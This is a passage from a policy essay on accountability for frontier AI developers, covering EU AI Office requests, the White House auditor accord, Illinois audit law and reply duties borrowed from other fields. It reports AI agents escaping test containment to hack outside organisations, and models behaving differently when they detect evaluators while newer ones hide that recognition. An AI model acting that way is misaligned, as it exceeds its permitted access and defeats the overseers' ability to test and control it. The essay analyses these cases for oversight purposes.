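| September | An updated model report | A fresh justification |

Larkfield has to give reasons in February and March without being asked, which is more than California requires for an ordinary release. But it does not need the AI Office's approval, and the AI Office does not have to reply. The model report can arrive on the day of release, which leaves no time for anyone to question it beforehand. If the AI Office considers Larkfield to be acting in good faith, Larkfield can send an interim report with its justification on 1 March and provide most of the evidence by 22 March.

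The incident report in June is mostly a filing. Larkfield first has to respond to someone else's doubts when it receives the AI Office's request in July. The AI Office could ask why Larkfield expected its safeguards to hold, compare the answer with the March report, and demand a larger random sample of test results. If the AI Office never asked anything, the model report would differ from a model card mainly in being much longer and having hardly any readers.

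If the attack undermines the reasons Larkfield gave in March, the Code requires it to update its report within a reasonable time and do another round of risk assessment, so it should not wait until September. Larkfield first judges whether its reasons still hold, but the AI Office can challenge that judgement with another request.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

For a year before its powers took effect, the AI Office received information from developers and held what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the approach in that period as very cooperative.

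On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the companies' hacking incidents, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. An official said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, private reporting to the Commission was working to some extent before the Commission could require it.

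The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk received extra ones. The Commission did not name the companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

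Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", which is a little confusing. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, uses "simple request" for questions about AI systems that a company may decline to answer, although any answer must be correct. The Act's rules on general-purpose models do not provide for optional requests. A developer that treated its letter as optional would therefore take a considerable risk.

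Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story. Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

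The AI Office could tell OpenAI that its answers were inadequate and demand better ones, which the investigators OpenAI invited could not do. Nobody has published the questions or the replies, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office asked about the decisions of OpenAI's managers. A request is only a preliminary step, and by early December the Commission did not seem to have announced formal proceedings against either company.

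### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

Constantin (2026) also reported, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could argue that the Commission has no authority over the internal prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the prototype was never on the EU market.

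The AI Office can point out that OpenAI signed a Code that covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. The argument about prototypes is also weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, if it was already on the EU market. And how a company contains its agents during tests is some evidence of whether it can manage the risks of the models it sells.

The last reply seems good enough to justify questions, but perhaps not a fine for the attack itself. A voluntary Code cannot extend the Act, so OpenAI could sign it and still dispute the Commission's authority over an unreleased model. A court might eventually have to decide. If OpenAI won, the EU's main forum for questioning developers would have little power over models they use only internally, even though these may be their most capable.

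### Too few people to ask

In mid-2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to read long technical reports, follow up incidents and deal with replies from dozens of companies. The chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later recommendation by the research group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

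The AI Office's workload may also grow quickly. The drafters assumed the chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to focus on frontier models.

Legislators responded partly to the shortage by stating in the amended Act that the AI Office should have "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process. The Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and appoint outsiders to evaluate models. These experts can help with difficult technical questions, but the Office needs enough staff of its own to identify which questions to ask.

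### Answering in private

The Act requires the Commission to keep business secrets and other confidential information private. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as necessary. When AFP asked about the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission was in close contact with the companies but gave no details (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

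A developer can therefore be answerable to the AI Office while the public has no way to tell. If a company received no letter in August, it might have answered everything already, or the AI Office might have asked it too little. Bovens would probably count a demanding private exchange as accountability, but not as public accountability, because outsiders can't follow it.

The best argument for secrecy is that it lets the AI Office see much more. Anthropic kept much of the key evidence out of METR's public November assessment. Under the Code, by contrast, a developer must give the AI Office its model report without redactions unless national security law requires them. A published report would have to leave out working attacks and details useful for making weapons, and engineers might be less willing to admit doubts in it.

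Confidentiality also protects companies that have done nothing wrong, because a newspaper could easily present a request for information as an accusation.

The main argument against secrecy is that it makes the AI Office hard to check. Forums sometimes leave their powers unused, as in the research Schillemans mentioned. If the AI Office accepted weak answers because it was short of staff or wanted to preserve a cooperative relationship, outsiders could not object. The Office is also tasked with encouraging AI development in Europe, which gives it another reason to be patient with developers. Secrecy also keeps model reports from independent researchers who might spot mistakes in them.

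There is a strong case for keeping technical details secret, but a much weaker one for concealing that the AI Office made a request. The Office could publish the company's name, the subject and the date of a request, and later state whether the company had answered adequately, without revealing trade secrets. It might have good reason to delay publication during a sensitive investigation. The public knows about the October requests only because Virkkunen chose to mention them.

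The Commission can also prevent companies from claiming too much secrecy. In formal proceedings, it can make a company justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. It can disclose information despite the company's objection if there is an overriding interest in doing so. METR, by contrast, could only ask Anthropic to reconsider a redaction.

Even a finding that a developer broke the rules for general-purpose models might not have to be made public. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that companies build on their own models, such as ChatGPT. When it decides that one of these systems breaks the rules, the July amendments require it to publish the decision, the company's name and any penalty. The Commission's implementing regulation on general-purpose models contains no equivalent duty, though the Commission usually announces large fines anyway.

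## Audits promised to the White House and audits required by state law

The EU relies on a public regulator to question developers, while politicians in the United States have turned to private auditors. The White House has persuaded six companies to each promise to hire one, and Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to do so.

### What six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page pact, known as both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four things that companies training and deploying frontier models should have.

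1. Internal controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.

2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.

3. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working.

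4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Meta is one of the six signatories, although it has not signed the EU's Code of Practice. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but are not among the six.

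The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. When Trump named the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and would be an obvious agency to act against a company that broke a public promise. State attorneys general can also sue over deceptive practices. Bonta's lawsuit already accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety practices, and a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned might face a similar claim.

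In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the pact as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but said it left questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters, "this is a start".

### Deadlines for hiring an auditor but not for the audit

The accord originally had no dates. The White House published several dates after the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement.

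| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet and review its compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet its December deadline by signing a contract. An auditor hired on the last day would have a month before the board committee's review, and the standards for the controls don't have to exist until the day that review is due. The committee will therefore probably have to rely mostly on the company's own staff for its first review.

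The accord also barely defines the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not settle who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then issue a favourable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) adds that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't.

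Both writers work for firms that sell audits, and strict rules would keep out some of their cheaper competitors. They are probably right about the market, though, because if any auditor satisfies the accord, a company has little reason to pay for one that spends three months interviewing its staff. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether METR, SecureBio or Accenture, which Anthropic named as evaluators in October, would qualify.

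Suppose Larkfield signed the accord and hired an auditor, who found that Larkfield's monitoring missed a tenth of its internal agents. The auditor would report this to the board committee, which might order an immediate fix or give the managers until the summer. Either way, Larkfield would not have to tell the public or the White House. The managers would have answered to the board, which may be a demanding forum, but the company would not have answered to anyone outside it.

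### Illinois requires an audit every year

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. Much of it resembles the laws in California and New York. The main addition is that a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in the United States.

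The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but the audits begin a year later (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The six companies that signed the accord should therefore have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires any.

According to a summary of the audit rules by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report of the audit must be published within 30 days, and must also be sent to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

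Illinois's audit requirement partly solves SB 53's problem of how officials find out about violations. Every year, an auditor who has been inside the company will report on whether it followed its framework.

But the auditor checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. An Illinois auditor could have given an outside judgement on the safeguard that OpenAI was accused of skipping for GPT-5.3-Codex, but only if it audited OpenAI against the Preparedness Framework rather than the vaguer Frontier Governance Framework. Annual audits therefore give companies another reason to write vague frameworks, unless auditors are willing to report that a promise is too vague to check.

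Carahsoft's list of audit duties ends with publishing the report and sending it to officials, and doesn't include responding to the auditor's findings. If an auditor wrote that Larkfield's monitoring fell short of its framework, the Attorney General could open an investigation, but otherwise Larkfield could publish the criticism without comment. A right to dispute the findings would not ensure a response, because a company could choose not to use it.

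| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer, unless the auditor works unpaid as METR does | Presumably the developer, which must retain the auditor |
| What standard applies? | The company's own controls and minimum internal standards | The framework the company wrote |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the company agrees to show | The Act has requirements on access, but redactions limit what readers see |
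| Who reads the report? | The board committee | State officials, and the public in redacted form |
| Must the company answer the findings? | To its board | No separate duty to reply, but the Attorney General can sue over violations |
| What if there is no audit? | Criticism, and perhaps a claim of deception | A penalty |

### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

California and Virginia passed laws in 2026 about who may audit AI and how. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them alongside the Illinois law, which the group supports.

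California's SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI developers' claims. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit. As the coalition describes them, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. But several frontier developers are headquartered in California, so the registration rule could also apply to auditors they hire to comply with Illinois law or keep their promises to the White House.

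A registry mainly identifies the auditors. It could do more if the state refused to register incompetent firms or struck off dishonest ones, and officials could use SB 813's standards to judge them. Until those standards exist, according to the coalition, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It covers trustworthiness in AI products of every kind, so auditors can't use it to determine how well a developer should contain thousands of agents trained to hack.

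Virginia has not gone as far. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators might consider in early 2027. HB 797 does not require developers to undergo audits or auditors to hold a licence.

Illinois has required audits but has no settled standard for auditors. California is developing such standards, though it does not require audits itself. If California finishes them before 2028, the first Illinois auditors could adopt them voluntarily.

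### Four levels of assurance

An "independent audit" can mean that the auditor read a few policies or spent months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline |
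| AAL-2 | See more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result | Not yet feasible |

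METR's work with Anthropic illustrates the lower half of the scale. Its 2025 review relied heavily on the company's own answers, which is close to AAL-1. Its November 2026 assessment had much deeper access and more features of AAL-2. At AAL-4, METR would have found out if Anthropic had withheld an important set of data.

The accord sets no minimum level. A company could satisfy it with an AAL-2 audit, or with one that falls short of AAL-1 because the auditor only read policies and asked managers whether they followed them. The Illinois audit should at least have some of the breadth of AAL-2. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models among the subjects a developer's framework must cover, and the auditor checks compliance with that framework. Whether the audit also has the depth of AAL-2 will depend on how much evidence the auditor sees and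 how much it takes on trust.

If a company's framework is vague, an AAL-2 audit would give readers good reason to believe only that the company had kept very weak promises, because a high assurance level does not make the standard stricter. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and the industry's best practices as well as their own policies, which would help.

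Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to be careful about their estimate of the demand for audits, but it does little to weaken the distinction between the levels. They also say that their own field cannot reach the upper half of the scale.

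### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor that depends on a developer for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The Illinois ban on financial interests should stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it can't remove this incentive if the developer pays for the audit.

The usual reply is that auditors need a reputation for honesty. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. Andersen's collapse probably frightened other accountants, but Andersen also had a reputation to lose and approved the accounts anyway.

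Better evidence comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

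One could try the same with AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and occasionally have a second team repeat part of the work. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because a smokestack reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. There are also few qualified auditors, and a developer would worry about showing its secrets to a firm it had not chosen.

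Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry. They also want standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for the auditor with the most convenient terms.

Auditors who refuse payment can still face other pressures. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo worries that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe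 for cultural capture".

Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because having a million documents is as useless to them as having none. That access makes an audit informative, but it also exposes the auditor to this social pressure. Sending different auditors each year would reduce the pressure, but they would lack some of the knowledge that helped METR compare Anthropic's answers over time.

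### Audits that check the paperwork

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case against relying on audits. He argued that as audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other institutions, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work rather than the work itself. Organisations responded by producing whatever an auditor could check. An audit could then become a ritual that reassured the public but revealed little about how well the organisation did its job.

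The White House accord is vulnerable to this criticism because only its first layer monitors the models, while the other three check that monitoring. An external auditor could confirm that an internal team exists, meets every two weeks and records each alert, without finding out whether an agent could evade the controls. The Illinois audit has a similar weakness, since a developer can comply with its framework by running a test that is too easy.

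Power's argument applies less well to some of OpenAI's failures, where the procedures themselves were at fault. An auditor who read the records and interviewed staff might have noticed that alerts, such as the one on 27 June, were not reaching the right people. Duball also relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. An auditor who interviewed those employees could have told the board about their concerns.

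An auditor should also test whether the controls work. Desai describes a joint offering by the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, because an auditor limited to the company's tests can only confirm that the company ran them.

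Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that evaluators can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Somebody also has to set measurement standards, report failed checks to the right people outside the company, and require companies to fix deficiencies. Otherwise, Bogen warned, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". The accord leaves the company and its board to fix any deficiencies. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives the report, but a serious weakness that violates neither the framework nor the law might have no legal consequence.

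### Methods that lag behind the models

An AI auditor may have to test a model with abilities that no earlier model had, and so may not be able to reuse last year's methods the way a financial auditor can. There is also no agreement on what a rigorous AI audit includes.

Models may also behave differently when they are being examined. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. With users who seemed to work for an AI company, the models were on average slightly more cautious, and their reasoning was slightly longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which would make the effect harder for an auditor to notice.

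Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past conversations don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Samples of ordinary use can show whether a model behaves as it did in its tests, but an auditor still has to design tests for dangers that have not yet appeared. Steinhardt says the field does not really know how to solve this.

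The Illinois audits happen yearly, which makes the lag worse. According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply. Annual checks would still suit matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another review, and automatic monitoring would cover daily changes.

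Under this scheme, Larkfield's auditor might conclude in March that the company's agents could not reach the internet as long as Larkfield kept its test servers separate. If Larkfield connected the servers in May, the conclusion would lapse at once, and nobody could cite it until the auditor checked again. The Illinois Act could still be useful as a minimum, but readers could not learn from an annual report when its conclusions had expired.

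### A standards body for the industry

In mid-September 2026, two weeks before the accord, CNN reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would examine advanced models before deployment. According to Rubio-Licht, the talks grew out of Hassabis's proposal in July for an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

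FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees it. A body with those powers over AI developers could decide which auditors were acceptable and stop a developer from replacing a strict one. A voluntary association could write the same rules, but a developer that disliked an audit's result could leave.

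OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that American and leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the expertise and little reason to be lenient, but they might exaggerate a competitor's faults or agree to go easy on one another.

Brundage and colleagues propose supervising the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval over its standards. This would answer most of Desai's questions about who counts as an auditor, and it would leave technical details to people who can revise them quickly.

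The accord provides for none of this supervision. The six companies promised to meet regularly and set standards among themselves, so the same companies may write the standards, choose the auditors and receive the audit reports.

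## Duties to reply in other fields, and a design for AI developers

Neither the White House accord nor Illinois's audit law requires a developer to reply publicly to its auditor. Developers seldom reply to outside findings unprompted. The Belfer Center researchers found no qualifying public response to 86% of the findings that pointed to a significant risk. In some other fields, a party that receives a recommendation from an outside body must either adopt it or publicly explain why it won't.

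### Replies to accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. Many of its recommendations go to agencies in the Department of Transportation that write safety rules, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of it, with a timetable for anything it will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB posts the recommendations and replies in a free online database. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on airline safety recommendations that the department has refused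 or not finished carrying out, and explain any missed deadlines.

The NTSB, not the department, decides whether a reply is good enough. It keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or sees no prospect of action. This usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. When the NTSB closes a recommendation as "unacceptable", it prints the agency's reply beside its own assessment.

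One such pair in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* concerns airlines in upheaval, for example after a merger or bankruptcy. The NTSB had asked the FAA to remind its inspectors of existing guidance on the risks. The FAA replied that it had told all employees about the accident in question in its daily staff bulletin. The NTSB pointed out that the bulletin came out before the recommendation and did not emphasise the guidance. A reader can see in a few lines that the FAA's reply did not address the recommendation.

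In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. That rate excludes open recommendations. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with replies that the NTSB considered unacceptable. *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, examined 25 years of aviation recommendations to the FAA and found that nearly a quarter had ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

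Cost explains some of the refusals. A former FAA administrator told Featherston and colleagues that the FAA has to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would make travel safer. This division seems sensible, as long as the FAA states its reasons and others can check its estimates. But it can leave a known danger in place for years. The NTSB has asked since 2016 for flight data recorders on all charter and similar flights, and at least 19 people have died in later accidents that led it to repeat the request.

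The NTSB also sends recommendations to companies, but the 90-day duty to reply applies only to the Secretary. A railway or an aircraft manufacturer can ignore a recommendation without breaking this law. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a duty on the regulator, so a rule for developers has to extend the duty to companies.

### Meta's replies to its Oversight Board

Meta has accepted a duty of this kind for its social networks. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days. The company, then called Facebook, originally promised to respond within 30 days (Facebook, 2020).

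Meta had answered 326 recommendations from its Oversight Board by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Some replies led to visible changes, including labels on AI-generated images and videos from May 2024. So at least one frontier AI developer already has staff who answer outsiders' recommendations by a deadline.

Meta and the Oversight Board give different figures for how often Meta adopts the Board's recommendations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the share it had committed to implement, or to explore implementing, at 80%. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives 74%, including work in progress and things Meta says it already does.

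| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 |

Outsiders could therefore confirm full implementation for 60 of 315, or 19%. The 26 in the last row show a risk for anyone drafting a duty to reply, because a company can meet its deadline while answering an easier question than the one it received.

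The Board has tried to prevent this by stating in advance what would count as success. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study posts, the Board asked it to admit CrowdTangle's former users to the new tool within three weeks of applying. Meta was to supply a full list of those users and show that at least 75% had received access on time. Meta reported a new application portal, declined to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation "complete". The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could carry on their work with the new tool. Meta's closing update described improvements to the tool but reported no survey results.

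Privacy may justify withholding a list of names, but it hardly prevents a company from publishing a percentage. The Board keeps its own tally, so Meta's label is not conclusive, but the Board cannot make Meta reopen a recommendation.

### Audit replies under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies themselves have a legal duty to reply. The largest online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act. If the auditor's opinion on any duty is not positive, the audit report must recommend specific measures, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The company then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report". For each recommendation it refuses, it must explain why and set out any other steps it has taken to comply.

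Under the Act, companies also send the audit to the European Commission and a national authority, and must publish it within three months, according to EU Reporter's *Digital economy*. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. The next annual audit also checks whether the company kept its promises.

The reports follow a compulsory template. X's report (2025) has separate fields for justifying a refusal and for alternative measures, so a blank is easy to spot. In its *TIUC DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X answered one recommendation by saying it was considering "the best alternative approach to compliance", perhaps a new contact form, and promised to act by the second quarter of 2025. This answer is vague about the measure but gives a date that the next auditor can check.

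There appears to be no official count of how many recommendations platforms adopt. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors. Google, for instance, used Ernst & Young for its first two audits.

| | NTSB | Oversight Board | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must reply | The Secretary of Transportation | Meta, by its own promise | The platform, by law |
| What triggers the duty | A safety recommendation | A policy recommendation | A recommendation after an opinion that is not positive |
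| Deadline | 90 days | 60 days | One month |
| What a refusal needs | Detailed reasons | A public response | A justification and any alternative measures |
| Who follows up | The NTSB, and Congress for airline safety | The Board's own data team | The next auditor, the Commission and a national authority |

### When having to answer improves judgement

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on whether people think better when they expect to justify themselves, and found that this depends heavily on the circumstances. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to an audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask,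 and cared more about how people reached a judgement than about a particular result.

In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, participants read evidence about a man accused of murder. Those who saw the incriminating evidence first tended to think him guiltier than those who saw the same evidence in the opposite order. The effect disappeared among participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but telling them afterwards did not help. In later work with Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, Tetlock found that people who had already committed themselves to an opinion responded to accountability by defending it more rigidly.

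A developer that doesn't have to explain itself until after it releases a model is in much the same position as those people. It has announced the product, and its staff have good reason to collect arguments for the decision they have already made.

Participants who knew what their audience thought about a political question often shifted their own stated opinion towards the audience's view, while those who didn't know considered more sides of the question. A company that always answers to the same friendly reviewer may similarly learn to tailor its answers to what that reviewer likes.

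Evidence on judging people by process or by outcome is more mixed than the 1999 review suggested. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people were less inclined to put more money into a failing product if they expected others to judge how they decided, rather than how the investment turned out. Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. But in their study, those judged on their accuracy predicted better than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Judging the reasoning led forecasters to share more useful knowledge with others, and combining the two gave some of the benefits of each.

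The participants were individuals, many of them students, and such experiments don't show how a company with lawyers and a launch date would behave. Still, the findings suggest asking developers for reasons before release, varying who reviews the answers, and checking predictions against results.

### A proposal for verification organisations

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a fuller system for AI. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed outside body that tests whether an AI system meets set requirements. California's SB 813 provides for such bodies.

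Before testing, an IVO would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. A company that objected to a request for evidence would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If evidence were still missing, the IVO could issue a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company could not pass by withholding unfavorable records.

For each serious deficiency, the IVO would specify the evidence needed to show that the company had fixed it. The company could then take corrective action or dispute the finding with reasons. The IVO would test any fix, including whether it had broken something else. Technical disputes would go to one or more other IVOs that had no part in the original work. Kalkar and colleagues call this a skilled IVO panel, after the "skilled person" reviews that Britain's financial regulator can require. Any disagreements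 the panel did not resolve would stay visible in the record.

Different readers would see different parts of that record.

| Reader | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The company and the body that licenses IVOs, plus a regulator or court where corrective action is needed | The full report, including confidential material |
| Arbitrators and dispute panels | The parts relevant to their case |
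| A developer and a business using its model | Findings about their own systems, without each other's secrets |
| Standards bodies, researchers who validate tests, and policymakers | Anonymous, combined results |
| The public | A structured statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits |

This would stop the company from choosing the IVO, hiding the result or declaring its own repair complete. But the public statement need not include the company's reply, so a citizen could learn that a model had failed but not how the company responded. Kalkar and colleagues also set no deadline for the company's "opportunity to respond". They acknowledge that much of what the system needs, including accredited evaluators and validated tests, does not exist yet. Two of them belong to Humane Intelligence, and all four belong to other organisations in the field, some of which could gain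 work from such a system.

### A reply rule for AI developers

A narrower rule could start sooner, because it needs only a registry, a list of qualified reviewers and a public authority that can issue fines. It would combine the NTSB's power to reject a bad answer, the Digital Services Act's template and one-month deadline, and the Oversight Board's practice of stating its tests in advance.

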